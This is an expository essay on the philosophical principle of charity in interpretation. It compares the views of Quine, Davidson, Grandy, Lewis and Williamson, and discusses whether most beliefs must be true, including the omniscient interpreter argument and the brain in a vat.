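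Suppose a man feels water drip on his head from an air conditioner and says "It's raining." His statement would be true if he used "rain" to cover drips from air conditioners. But he would take the remark back long before he gave up the belief that rain doesn't come from air conditioners. On the weighted version of charity, he means what everyone else means by "rain" and has made a mistake.

### Avoiding startling errors

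Quine cited Wilson with approval in *Word and Object*, but gave weaker advice. If someone seems to assert something startlingly false, Quine suspects a hidden difference of language. He says "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Siantonas compares this with David Hume's argument that a witness is always more likely to be wrong than a miracle is to have happened. Quine similarly thinks one linguist is more likely to have made a mistake than a whole people is to believe something absurd.

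Quine applies this above all to logic. Labinaz, in *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation*, gives the example of a speaker who, according to the linguist's translation manual, has said that the rabbit is on the grass and is not on the grass. The linguist should suspect her manual. To find "not", she looks for a word that turns sentences people accept into sentences they reject. To find "and", she looks for a word that joins two sentences into one that people accept only when they accept both. If someone accepts the joined sentence but rejects one of its parts, the linguist has a reason not to translate the joining word as "and". Her speakers will largely respect elementary logic, because she used that logic to identify the words.

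Quine later summed up his advice as "Save the obvious". He called a sentence obvious if nearly everyone would accept it without hesitation, as with "1 + 1 = 2", or "It is raining" when people are standing in the rain. This maxim gives the linguist no reason to expect her speakers to be right about the stars. It also doesn't settle who "Aristotle" refers to in Jackman's example, because none of the fifteen beliefs need be startling. The maxim can also conflict with Jackman's version of charity, under which an interpreter should give up an obvious truth if enough of the speaker's less obvious beliefs weigh against it.

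### Coherence and correspondence

Davidson asks for more than Quine does. His principle of charity has two parts. Coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely consistent and logical, and correspondence requires her to find most of his beliefs true by her own standards. According to Labinaz, Davidson thinks the two support each other because someone who starts with mostly true beliefs and reasons well is more likely to infer true beliefs than false ones.

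An interpreter who tries to make a speaker's beliefs true "by her own lights" is maximising his agreement with her, because she can compare his beliefs with the facts only by using her own beliefs about the facts. If her beliefs are mistaken, they can lead her to mistranslate him. Suppose she thinks that whales are fish, and she meets a speaker who uses one word for dogs, cows and whales but never for trout. If the word means "mammal", he is right about whales, but she will think he is wrong. She may therefore prefer to translate it as "large animal", because then she agrees with him, whereas maximising truth would give her no such reason to avoid "mammal".

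Lewis considers the objection that charity by our lights rests only on our opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This seems unanswerable as advice for finding out what a speaker believes, but it is less convincing as an account of what makes the speaker's beliefs what they are. A speaker's word doesn't stop meaning "mammal" because his interpreter knows too little about whales. So an interpretationist who wants charity to be part of the nature of belief has a reason to prefer truth to agreement.

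Coherence and correspondence can also conflict. Take the mother who believed that every museum in town closes on Mondays, and suppose that nobody has yet mentioned the maritime museum to her. Correspondence alone favours crediting her with the true belief that it is open on Mondays, while coherence favours the false belief that it is closed, which follows from her other beliefs. Most people would attribute the false belief to her, and Davidson could agree, because he allows for explicable errors. Siantonas notes that Davidson moved from telling interpreters to maximise agreement to telling them to optimise it within a single 1973 paper.

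Jackman thinks that Davidson has combined two different principles. A principle about rationality helps an interpreter decide which sentences a speaker accepts. Wilson's rule applies only once she knows that, and helps her find what the sentences mean. Suppose a hiker meets a bear. An interpreter needs some idea of how people think to work out what he now believes and wants. Wilson's rule, as Jackman understands it, concerns only what the hiker means by "bear".

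### What people would think in the agent's place

In *Reference, meaning, and belief*, Grandy (1973) proposed replacing charity with a principle of humanity. An interpreter who follows it gives an agent the attitudes that people would have in the agent's circumstances, including mistaken ones. Grandy thought that we translate what people say mainly to predict what they will do. For that we need to know how their beliefs and desires connect, and our best model for this is ourselves.

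Siantonas gives the example of a bridegroom whose words are translated in two ways. In the first translation, he wants to dance with his bride but believes he will look clumsy. We can predict that he will dance, because we know how much such occasions matter to people. In the second, he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. We couldn't predict anything from that, so the translation would be useless even if it fitted everything he had said so far.

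Grandy's main example against maximising truth, which Siantonas retells, is set at a party. Paul arrives and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher." He is looking at a man who is drinking a martini but isn't a philosopher. Another man with a martini, out of sight in the garden, is a philosopher. An interpreter who wants to make Paul's statement true should take him to mean the man in the garden. But then she credits him with a true belief about someone he has never seen or heard of. According to the principle of humanity, Paul has a false belief about the man in front of him, because in Paul's place we would have no beliefs about the man in the garden but might easily take a stranger for a philosopher.

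The party example is a good objection to counting truths one sentence at a time. It is weaker against Davidson, whose interpreter also allows for errors that she can explain. Jackman's weighted version can answer it too. He argues that people have deep, mostly unspoken commitments about how perception and memory connect them with things, for example that a memory of Peter comes from having met Peter. Paul would similarly give up the claim that this man is a philosopher long before he gave up his own claim to be talking about the man he is looking at. An interpreter who reads Paul so that the weightier belief is true will conclude that Paul is wrong about the man's profession.

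This answer works for Paul, but it now depends mostly on his connection with the man in front of him. A two-year-old who points at a cat and says "dog" is also talking about the cat, and she probably has no view about how perception works. Jackman can reply that a commitment need not be a thought, and that she shows hers by looking again at the cat when someone corrects her. But then it isn't clear how much the weighted version differs from the claim that people usually talk about what they are looking at.

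The principle of humanity also differs from coherence. In the experiment at Plymouth Polytechnic, most students accepted an invalid argument when they already believed its conclusion. An interpreter looking for coherence has some reason to seek a reading on which the conclusion follows. An interpreter who follows Grandy can say that the students reasoned badly, because people do in that situation. To apply his principle well, she needs to know a good deal about how people go wrong, and the principle offers little help with a creature whose mind works quite differently from ours.

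### Lewis's common method

Lewis keeps the word "charity" but revises what it requires. He starts with a crude version, on which the beliefs and desires an interpreter ascribes to Karl should match ours as far as other constraints allow. He then allows for differences between Karl's life and ours. The interpreter should at least not credit Karl with beliefs of ours that he has had no reason to share. She should even credit him with mistakes that we would have made with his evidence and training.

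Lewis's improved principle makes these allowances more exact. It uses the idea of an inductive method, which is a rule that takes a body of evidence and yields a set of beliefs. An interpretation of Karl is acceptable only if some single method, M, meets two conditions:

- M, applied to our lifetime's evidence, yields approximately our beliefs.
- M, applied to Karl's lifetime's evidence, yields approximately the beliefs that the interpretation gives Karl.

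Suppose the interpreter has caught a ferry 18 times and it has left on time 17 times. Laplace's simple method is to add one to the number of successes, add two to the number of trials, and divide. This gives her a credence of 18/20, or 0.9, that the next ferry will be on time. Karl has caught the ferry only 8 times, all in a stormy winter, and it left on time twice, so the same method gives him a credence of 3/10, or 0.3. On the crude version she would attribute her own 0.9 to Karl, but on the improved version she attributes 0.3 to him, because she would have had that credence herself after eight stormy crossings, even though she now thinks it is badly wrong.

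Lewis treats desires in the same way. A common system of basic values must yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his. Karl may want to leave home late for the ferry when the interpreter wants to leave early, but both desires could come from a shared dislike of waiting on a cold pier, combined with different beliefs. The match need only be approximate, because training can change someone's methods and values as well as his evidence. Karl may have learned to avoid hasty generalisation, for example, or to enjoy raw eel.

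Lewis leaves his principle ambiguous. He speaks of errors that we "would have made, or should have made" in Karl's position. If the standard is what we would have believed, his principle is close to Grandy's, which is how Jackman reads it. If it is what we should have believed, the principle concerns rationality, and an interpreter needs a further reason before attributing a common fallacy to Karl. Robert Williams has since developed the second idea. According to Siantonas, Williams holds that the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person's actions most reasonable in light of their experiences.

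Under Lewis's Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for his behaviour. Lewis uses "behaviour" to mean bodily movements, such as fingers moving along a certain path. He excludes descriptions such as "signing a cheque" because they already assume something about what Karl intends. He states the principle in terms of decision theory. What Karl does at a given moment should have at least as much expected utility as anything else he could do then, given his credences and how much he wants each outcome.

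The two principles are more useful together. The Rationalization Principle alone doesn't determine whether the woman with the umbrella expects rain or just hates getting wet. But if she has just heard a reliable forecast of an even chance of rain, a method like ours will yield a credence near 0.5, so charity helps to settle the question without any need to offer her bets.

Lewis adds four constraints that deal with language:

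- **Truthfulness.** Karl's attitudes should fit a convention of truthfulness. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he should want not to say it unless there is a lion, expect the same of others, and believe that there is a lion when he hears it.
- **Generativity.** A finite and fairly simple set of rules should yield the meanings of all his sentences.
- **Manifestation.** What Karl is disposed to say should normally show what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive or keep a secret.
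- **Triangle.** Karl should have the same beliefs and desires whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thinks some of the six principles may be redundant and that he may have missed others. They come from what he calls our common-sense theory of persons, a mass of platitudes about how people think and act. He holds that these platitudes implicitly define belief and desire. Jackman complains that Lewis makes little effort to show that charity is one of these platitudes.

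### Making the speaker know the most

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson proposed that a principle of charity should maximise knowledge instead of true belief. On this view, the correct interpretation, other things being equal, is the one on which the speaker's judgements express the most knowledge. Knowledge requires more than truth, since a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge.

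In Williamson's example, Emanuel is confident that he can read people's characters and life histories in their faces. He looks at Celia, a stranger standing in front of him, and forms many detailed beliefs about her past, all of them false. By coincidence, they are all true of Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of. If his "she" referred to Elsie, most of his beliefs would be true, but he is obviously thinking about Celia.

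Williamson explains this by comparing how much Emanuel knows under each interpretation. If "she" refers to Elsie, Emanuel has many true beliefs, but they are true by luck and he knows none of them. If "she" refers to Celia, he at least knows that she is standing in front of him, and a few other things he can see. Taking "she" to refer to Celia therefore credits him with more knowledge but fewer true beliefs.

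Williamson holds that a causal link matters to what a thought is about when it is a channel for knowledge. He rejects the simpler view that Emanuel is thinking about Celia because she causes his thoughts. Many things cause a thought without being what it is about, and he argues that a causal theory does little to explain which causes count. He also wants an account that might cover thoughts about numbers, which don't cause anything.

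Williamson considers a harder version of the case, in which Emanuel does know Elsie and knows all of these things about her. Counting knowledge seems to favour Elsie again. Williamson answers that Emanuel bases his judgements on looking at Celia's face, not on what he knows about Elsie, so they would not express that knowledge even if "she" referred to Elsie.

McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, accepts that causal links matter but denies that knowledge explains why. He changes the example so that Emanuel is looking at Celia's reflection and makes only one other judgement, that she is standing in front of him, which is now false. Emanuel knows nothing on either interpretation, yet he still seems to be thinking about Celia. McGlynn admits that it may be unfair to stipulate that Emanuel makes no other judgements, since in real life he would probably also notice the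 colour of her hair.

McGlynn's better example is set in a drug trial. Jane has taken a hallucinogen and seems to see several people in her cubicle. Only one of them, Helen, is real, and Jane can't tell her from the others. Jane keeps her attention on Helen and judges, correctly, that she is beautiful and has freckles and green eyes. These beliefs are about Helen, but McGlynn argues that they aren't knowledge. Jane knows that she has good reason to distrust her eyes, and she could easily have attended to one of the imaginary figures and formed untrue beliefs.

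In both cases, knowledge maximization gives the interpreter no answer. That is less serious than giving her a wrong one, and Williamson could use something else to decide these cases. But if Jane's causal link with Helen can settle whom Jane is thinking about without providing knowledge, Emanuel's link with Celia could presumably do the same for him. The drug trial is also a direct counterexample to Williamson's separate claim that, roughly, a causal link lets us refer to something if and only if it lets us gain knowledge of it.

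Williamson could retreat to the weaker claim that the link would provide knowledge in other circumstances, for instance if Jane had taken a placebo. McGlynn has no counterexample to this claim, but he doubts it achieves much, because Williamson had hoped to show that beliefs by their nature tend to be knowledge, and the weaker claim doesn't imply that. McGlynn also thinks this hope was misplaced, since an account of belief should leave room for past societies whose views about morality, religion or science were mostly false.

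In *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*, Al-Khalfa raises a different problem, using a case adapted from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A man meets Jones, a butcher, at the market. The next day he sees Smith raking leaves in the distance, mistakes him for Jones, and accepts the sentence "Jones is raking leaves". "Jones" is Jones's name, so the sentence is false if Jones is asleep at home. Al-Khalfa lists eight sentences the man accepts, such as "Jones is this guy" and "Jones was at the market", and counts how many express something the man knows. The count is four if "Jones" refers to Jones but six if it refers to Smith, because the mistaken claim that Jones is this guy becomes the trivial truth that Smith is Smith. An interpreter who maximised knowledge in this way would change the meaning of a name every time someone mistook one person for another.

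Counting each known fact once, however many sentences express it, gives the right result, with four facts for Jones and two for Smith. But Al-Khalfa supposes that the man also thinks of Jones as "that guy" he saw at the market. The man's knowledge of Jones can then be expressed in sentences that don't contain the name, and in a longer list of sentences the two interpretations tie at seven facts each. Al-Khalfa notes that counting true beliefs leads to the same problem.

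Siantonas concludes from such cases that an interpreter should look at how people form beliefs and choose the interpretation on which the agent is best disposed to gain knowledge. Jane's habit of believing what she sees is a good one, although it doesn't give her knowledge during the drug trial. This proposal is close to Lewis's because it emphasizes how beliefs are formed, and it seems more promising than any approach based on counting.

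### The island newspaper

Suppose a woman called Ines has spent her life on an island with a single newspaper, which for years has reported a war on the mainland. There is no war. The editor has invented thirty battles, each with a date and a town, and Ines believes every report. By coincidence, each town was holding a carnival on that date, though nobody on the island knows this. Ines also has six general beliefs about battles, for example that soldiers kill one another in them, and she knows these from her grandfather, who fought in a real one. All six are true of battles and false of carnivals. She hoards tinned food and keeps writing to beg a cousin on the mainland to leave.

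Thirty of Ines's thirty-six beliefs are true if "battle" means carnival when she uses it, but only six are true if it means battle. An interpreter who extended Wilson's count to ordinary nouns would therefore conclude that Ines has many true beliefs about carnivals. Jackman's weights reverse this result, because Ines would drop any of the thirty reports before she agreed that nobody fights in battles. Quine would find it startling for her to think that soldiers kill one another at carnivals, and would blame the translation.

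On Davidson's view, coherence counts heavily against interpreting Ines as meaning carnivals, which would give her no reason to hoard food, and the newspaper explains her thirty false beliefs. Grandy would say that anyone who had read only that newspaper would believe in the war. Lewis would add that the method that leads us to believe in real wars we have only read about would lead Ines to believe in this one. Williamson would count six pieces of knowledge if she means battles and none if she means carnivals.

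A ferryman from the mainland then comes ashore with a bandaged hand, which he cut on a winch, and Ines gives him a free coffee. Nearly everyone else on the island assumes he is a soldier, although the newspaper has often reported that hardly any soldiers leave the front. Ines may also assume he is a soldier, or she may just feel sorry for him.

Grandy's principle favours the first explanation, since it is what people in her position think. Davidson's favours the second, which explains the coffee without adding a false belief that fits poorly with what she has read. Lewis's also favours the second, provided that the method behind our own beliefs takes account of how rare such soldiers are. The other principles don't decide between them. Wilson's and Jackman's start from sentences she accepts, and she hasn't said anything about him. Neither belief would be silly enough for Quine's principle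 to count against it, and neither explanation gives her more knowledge than the other.

| Principle | What Ines believes happened in the thirty towns | Whether she thinks the ferryman is a soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson's count, extended to all words | Carnivals (true) | Undecided |
| Jackman's weighted truth | Battles (false) | Undecided |
| Quine's maxim | Battles (false) | Undecided |
| Davidson's coherence and correspondence | Battles (false) | Probably not |
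| Grandy's humanity | Battles (false) | Probably |
| Lewis's improved charity | Battles (false) | Probably not |
| Williamson's knowledge maximization | Battles (false) | Undecided |

The interpreter can ask Ines how she thinks the ferryman hurt his hand. If she says he must have been in the fighting, Davidson and Lewis can both accept that she has jumped to a conclusion, since neither expects a perfect fit.

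## Whether most of an agent's beliefs must be true

Ines, who believed in a war that her newspaper had invented, was wrong in thirty of her thirty-six beliefs about battles. She was presumably right about most other things, such as the way home and the price of tinned food. Davidson thought that a person can be badly wrong about one subject, but that nobody could be wrong about most things, because nothing would then make it correct to say that they had those beliefs and not others. If Davidson is right, he has also answered the sceptic who suggests that all our beliefs might fit together and still be false.

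### The omniscient interpreter

Davidson's best-known argument for this view imagines an interpreter who knows everything. Silcox (2007), in *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter*, notes that Davidson published the argument in 1977 and retracted it twenty-two years later, though Silcox himself thinks that philosophers have underestimated it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An interpreter could, in principle, understand anyone who has beliefs.
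2. An interpreter has to begin by assuming that she and the speaker agree about most things.
3. So anyone who has beliefs agrees about most things with any interpreter who understands him.
4. There could be an omniscient interpreter, who has no false beliefs.
5. So anyone who has beliefs agrees about most things with someone who is never wrong, which means that most of his beliefs are true.

The interpreter begins without knowing what the speaker means or what he believes, so she has to assume agreement. Davidson concludes that "charity is forced on us", since anyone who wants to understand other people must count them right in most matters. He dismisses the worry that this policy might lead the interpreter into massive error, because without it she could not identify any mistakes.

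Davidson says that the purpose of charity is to make disagreement possible, not to eliminate it. In Siantonas's example, someone says there is milk in the fridge, but the listener has just finished it. She can tell him he is wrong only because she takes him to believe that there is a fridge in the house, that fridges are cold and that milk keeps better in the cold. Without these shared beliefs, she would have little reason to think he was talking about milk or a fridge, and so no reason to think they disagreed.

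Siantonas also finds a more general motive for charity in Davidson's work. Unless a creature tends to be right more often than wrong, we have no reason to treat it as having beliefs. If a parrot said "It's raining" as often in sunshine as in rain, we would have no reason to think it had any beliefs about the weather, even mistaken ones.

### Believers nobody could understand

A sceptic might reply that some believers could be too strange for anyone like us to interpret. Davidson considers the quick answer that if we had evidence that we could not interpret an activity as speech, we would also have evidence that it was not speech. He believes this but admits it needs an argument, because without one it just makes translatability into a familiar language part of the definition of a language.

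Davidson starts by asking what would make an untranslatable activity a language. He considers several answers, such as that a language organises experience or fits the evidence, and concludes that they amount to the idea that its sentences are largely true. An alien language would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable". But according to the logician Alfred Tarski, a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must state when each of its sentences is true by translating that sentence into the theorist's own language, as in "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Davidson infers that we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation, and so have no clear idea of a language that is true but untranslatable.

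Davidson also discusses the suggestion that we might be able to translate the language of Saturn, and Saturnians the language of Pluto, although nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If we translated the Saturnian's words as saying that he was, we might start to doubt our translation. This is a good reason to be cautious about the Saturnian's report, but it doesn't show that the report would be false.

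The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives the example of people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not understand the theory of relativity, however long anyone explained it. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that physicists were not really saying anything, he would be wrong. Davidson can answer that these people would still understand physicists talking about cups and dogs, and that a partial failure of translation makes sense against a background of success. But the example makes it harder to rule out a mind that differs from ours much more than a physicist's differs from a child's.

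Davidson's first premise requires only that some possible interpreter could understand every believer, even if we could not. The omniscient interpreter is an obvious candidate. Interpretationists are already committed to this premise, but someone who rejects interpretationism has little reason to accept it, even in this weak form.

### From agreement to truth

Ward (1989), in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument*, discusses Jonathan Bennett's objection that an interpreter with mostly false beliefs could understand a speaker who shared them. Two readers of the island newspaper, for example, could discuss the war without misunderstanding each other, even if both were wrong about it. Colin McGinn made the related point in 1977 that even if each belief gets its content from its connections with many others, it does not follow that any of them are true.

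Davidson replied that false beliefs tend to undermine the identification of what they are about. If someone is wrong about too much, it becomes doubtful what he is wrong about. Ward thinks this reply fails on Davidson's own terms. Nobody can say whether a belief is true before knowing which belief it is, and according to Davidson, a belief's place in a pattern of beliefs determines which belief it is. A pattern of false beliefs might be just as coherent as a pattern of true ones.

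Ward therefore thinks the omniscient interpreter is essential, but he reverses the usual argument by asking whether we could understand *her*. The sceptic grants that a speaker could have only true beliefs. Ward argues that if this idea makes sense, we must in principle be able to interpret such a speaker, and that interpretation requires a shared and coherent body of beliefs. Since all her beliefs are true, he concludes, most of ours must be true as well. He thinks the argument needs only the possibility of understanding her, so it isn't refuted if an ordinary person could listen to her and understand nothing. He adds that she could be speaking the sceptic's own language.

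Bennett reverses the argument. He thinks it obvious that we could be mostly wrong and that an omniscient interpreter could still understand us, so he concludes that interpretation does not require agreement. Ward objects that Bennett assumes we could be mostly wrong, which is the point in dispute. That is fair, but Ward also assumes that interpretation always requires agreement, which Bennett denies.

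An omniscient interpreter seems to have no need to assume agreement. A human interpreter assumes it because she is ignorant, and she stops when she learns of something that would explain a mistake, such as haze over the water. An omniscient interpreter would already know of everything that could explain a mistake, including that the editor invented the battles and that Ines had no other source of news. Since charity allows for explicable error, she might attribute many more errors than a human interpreter would. Silcox similarly traces the argument's apparent implausibility to Davidson's suggestion that an omniscient interpreter would attribute beliefs by the same methods as a fallible human. He thinks that treating "belief" as an ambiguous term would solve the problem.

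### What a merely possible interpreter can show

In *Davidson's theism?*, Foley and Fumerton (1985) raise a different objection. They argue that Davidson needs an omniscient interpreter to exist, not just to be possible (Edward, 2026, *Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism*). Imagine a rule that every examiner must agree with most of a candidate's answers. If an examiner who knew all the correct answers marked the paper under this rule, most of the candidate's answers would have to be right. But if there is no such examiner, we can't tell from the rule whether they are.

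Anthony Brueckner replied that the interpreter need not live in our world. She could exist in another possible world and know everything about all possible worlds. She would then have only true beliefs about our surroundings and could compare our beliefs with hers.

Steven Reynolds instead imagines adding an omniscient interpreter to a world that lacks one and changing almost nothing else. The interpreter must find a person's beliefs largely true. His beliefs are the same in both worlds, and so are nearly all the facts they concern, so his beliefs must be largely true in the original world too. This seems a good answer to Foley and Fumerton, because what Ines believes about the war shouldn't depend on whether an omniscient interpreter exists.

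The sceptic can still deny that an omniscient interpreter is possible. Kirk Ludwig, as Edward reports, points out that accepting Davidson's account of interpretation gives the sceptic a reason to deny it. If every interpreter must find other people mostly right, and people might be mostly wrong, then there could be worlds in which no interpreter could be both omniscient and successful. Davidson said the idea of an omniscient interpreter was not absurd, but whether it is depends on whether people could be mostly wrong, which is the question he was trying to settle.

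It is also odd for an omniscient being to have to find out what people believe. Tim Crane and Vladimír Svoboda therefore suggest that she should know only what they call the hard facts, about people's bodies and surroundings, and work out the soft facts about meanings and beliefs from these. Lewis gave his interpreter of Karl the same starting point. But knowing the hard facts does not by itself commit an interpreter to finding Karl mostly right.

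### What causes a belief

Davidson came to rely more on an argument about causes, which does not require anyone to be omniscient. He developed it in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983). He argues that in the simplest cases, an interpreter learns what a belief is about by finding what regularly causes it. He also thinks that these regular causes help determine what the simplest beliefs are about, so most of those beliefs are true.

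An example from Siantonas shows how this works. Kurt and his neighbours say "Es regnet" when it is raining. One cloudy day, a neighbour standing well back from a window sees condensation running down it and says "Es regnet". Kurt, who is right beside the window, disagrees. Rain is what usually makes these people hold the sentence true, so the interpreter takes it to be about rain and concludes that the neighbour is mistaken. If condensation had always prompted the sentence, the interpreter would have taken it to be about condensation, and the neighbour would have been right. On either reading, mistakes are exceptions to a pattern of true beliefs.

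The causal argument also faces Williamson's question of which of a thought's many causes the thought is about. *Triangulating on thought and norms* traces a causal chain back from a television set to a junction box at the edge of the yard, the television station, events in the Middle East, the formation of the solar system and the Big Bang. When a viewer comes to believe that there is fighting abroad, the belief is about only one of these causes, the events in the Middle East.

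Davidson's answer involves a second person. When a child says "dog" and her mother looks at the same animal and corrects or encourages her, the relevant cause is the one they are both responding to. He compares this to triangulation, in which a surveyor locates a point by finding where two lines of sight cross. Requiring a shared cause rules out causes inside the child, such as the pattern of light on her retina, because her mother does not respond to that. It does less to rule out distant causes, because both of them share those. An interpreter can exclude the Big Bang, since it lies behind every belief equally and so can't explain why the child says "dog" now and "cat" later. But if the child and her mother were watching a dog on television, the interpreter would still have to choose between the dog and the picture on the screen as the relevant cause.

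In *Causation, Interpretation and Omniscience*, Crane and Svoboda (2004) argue that the causal view also conflicts with the omniscient interpreter. Suppose the interpreter believes that a cat is on the mat. According to Edward's summary, they reason that since she is omniscient, a causal law must connect the cat's position with her belief. Things connected by causal laws are hard facts, so her belief is a hard fact. But Davidson holds that interpretation could reveal everything there is to a belief, which makes all beliefs soft facts. Crane and Svoboda conclude that to keep his theory of mind, Davidson should give up the view that the object of a belief is its cause.

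The causal argument is most convincing for beliefs about what is in front of someone. For centuries, people who watched the sun cross the sky believed that it travelled round the earth. The earth's rotation caused this belief, but they did not believe that the earth rotates. Davidson can say that their simpler beliefs, such as that the sun was low in the west, were true. His argument therefore allows whole theories about the sky, and much of religion and medicine, to be false, as long as people are usually right about simple matters such as where the sun is.

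### Being wrong about the stars

McGinn thought that people could have wildly false beliefs about the stars and still be thinking about the stars. A people might believe that the stars are holes in a black dome with a fire burning behind it, and that a good climber could touch the dome from the highest mountain. They might still point at the stars and steer their boats by them, and it would be perverse to say that their beliefs were about something else.

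Siantonas reports that Davidson doubted whether anyone had ever really believed that the earth is flat, since a person who is wrong about so much may not be thinking of the earth at all. Siantonas replies that a flat earth was not an unreasonable hypothesis until people had good evidence against it, such as the fact that observers in distant places see different stars. Aristotle argued against the hypothesis and named three philosophers who accepted it, and it would be uncharitable to him to suppose that none of them really did.

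The causal argument helps McGinn here. The islanders' beliefs are about stars because stars cause them, even if the islanders' astronomy is false. Davidson could reply that the islanders still have many true beliefs about stars, such as that they are bright, that clouds hide them and that they keep the same patterns from night to night. This leaves open how many such beliefs someone needs in order to have the concept of a star. But if these simple beliefs support Davidson, then whether most of the islanders' beliefs are true depends on how we count them.

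### Counting beliefs

Suppose a woman has ten true beliefs and one false one, that Paris is in Belgium. If we join the false belief to each of the true ones with "and", she will accept ten more sentences, all false. She now has ten true beliefs and eleven false ones. If we join the same false belief to each of the original true ones with "or", she will accept another ten sentences, all true, which gives her twenty true beliefs and eleven false ones. We could keep adding true or false beliefs in this way indefinitely without her learning anything about the world.

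If we counted only the beliefs a person has thought of, we would leave out most of what an interpreter relies on. Jackman gives the example of a person's assumption that her bed will not turn to oatmeal while she sleeps. She would agree if asked, and she acts accordingly every night, but many people would hesitate to say that she believes it. Davidson's argument seems to need such assumptions, because people seldom think about the obvious truths they share with everyone else.

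Ward accepts that "most" can't refer to a simple ratio, since a person could have infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones. He follows Bruce Vermazen, who appeals to Quine's picture of beliefs as a connected web, tested together against experience. On this reading, agreement matters most for beliefs near the centre of the web, which a person would be least willing to give up. This reading makes better sense of Davidson's view but changes the conclusion. A man's belief in God may be as central to him as his belief that he has hands, but the causal argument supports only the second belief.

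Davidson could restrict his conclusion that most of an agent's beliefs must be true to the central beliefs an interpreter must share to understand anyone. The conclusion would then be safe but nearly trivial, because nobody could interpret an agent as being wrong about these beliefs. Laurier (1999), in *On the principle of charity and the sources of indeterminacy*, likewise doubts that Davidson's principles of interpretation imply that most beliefs are true, unless we understand the claim in a way that makes it largely trivial.

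### Beliefs with a biological purpose

The philosopher David Papineau wanted an account of belief that left more room for error. His teleological theory explains what beliefs represent by their biological purposes. Hearts have the purpose of pumping blood because natural selection favored them for doing so. On Papineau's view, a type of belief has the purpose of producing actions that will satisfy the agent's desires if a certain condition holds, and that condition must hold for the belief to be true. Learning can give beliefs purposes in a similar way, because people tend to keep habits of thought that serve them well.

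A belief can have a purpose that it rarely achieves. Suppose an animal takes every rustle in the grass to be a snake and runs, but only one rustle in a hundred comes from a snake. Running uses 1 unit of energy, and a bite does as much harm as losing 1,000 units. Over a hundred rustles, always running would use 100 units, far less than the harm from the one bite it would prevent. Natural selection would therefore favour the habit, even though 99 of every 100 of the resulting beliefs would be false.

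A charitable interpreter could describe the same animal without attributing any mistakes. If the animal's credence that there is a snake is only 0.01, its expected loss from staying put is 10 units, so it makes sense to run. The interpreter could decide between the two descriptions by looking at what else the animal does. If it warns its young and avoids that patch of grass for days, it probably believes there was a snake.

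Critics have replied that Papineau's theory has much the same consequences as charity. Purposes depend on past successes, so if no belief of this type had ever been true, the type would not have the purpose of responding to snakes. Discovering a belief's purpose also means finding an interpretation on which acting on it made sense for the animal's ancestors, which is close to what a charitable interpreter does. This reply seems only half right, because the theory requires some true beliefs in the past but doesn't require most beliefs to be true, or any to be true now.

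Papineau also hoped to answer philosophers who deny that reality is independent of our judgements, such as Hilary Putnam and Michael Dummett. *Naturalistic representation* (1991) objects that his theory largely takes an independent reality for granted, and that showing how people can make mistakes is not the same as showing that such a reality exists.

### A brain in a vat

Sceptics often illustrate massive error with a brain kept alive in a tank of fluid while a computer sends it the signals a body would send. The brain seems to see trees and talk to friends, but none are nearby. Davidson's arguments have different consequences depending on how long the brain has been in the tank.

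Suppose a surgeon put Ruth's brain in the tank last night, after she had lived normally for forty years. This morning she believes there is an oak outside her window. She learned the word "oak" from oaks, so an interpreter who knows her history should say her belief is about an oak and is false. Nearly all her beliefs about her present surroundings are false too, though she still has true beliefs about her childhood and about what oaks look like.

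Even if we could count beliefs, most of hers could eventually be false. Suppose she has 10,000 true beliefs, never loses any, and forms 100 false ones a day. Her false beliefs will outnumber the true ones on the hundred-and-first day, but nothing else about her mind needs to change then. If she stays in the tank for decades, the computer may gradually become the normal cause of what she calls "oaks", and the causal argument might then give us a reason to reinterpret her words, but it gives us none after a hundred days.

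A brain that has spent its whole life in a tank, connected to a computer, has never had any contact with trees. A particular state of the computer has always caused the brain to think what it would express as "There is a tree". According to the causal argument, this thought is about that state, and it is usually true because the computer is usually in that state when the brain has the thought. The brain is therefore not massively wrong about trees, since it has no beliefs about them.

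This answer gives the sceptic less comfort than he wanted, but he can restate his doubt. He can ask whether his thoughts are about trees or about states of a computer, rather than whether his beliefs about trees are true. His thoughts would seem the same to him either way. Davidson can reply that the sceptic asks this in his own words, so whatever "trees" means in his language, he is thinking about trees. That reply is correct, but a brain connected to the computer all its life could give it too.

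McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, thinks that charity disposes of scepticism too easily. If Davidson were right about interpretation, traditional worries about the external world and other minds would not arise. McGinn finds this absurd and concludes that interpretation is not inherently charitable. Davidson would accept the consequence and count it as a success. Finding the consequence absurd does not refute Davidson's argument, but McGinn is right that the sceptic's worry seems intelligible, and an account of belief ought to explain why.

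McGinn proposes that an interpreter work out a person's perceptual experiences first, and only then assign beliefs and meanings. On this method, a brain that has always been in a vat has experiences as of trees, so it presumably believes that there are trees and is wrong. But the interpreter would need some way to tell that these are experiences as of trees. If she relies on what normally causes them, she will conclude that they are experiences as of computer states, which are what Davidson takes the brain's beliefs to be about. McGinn therefore needs experiences to have their character independently of their normal causes. Many people find this plausible, but Davidson does not accept it.

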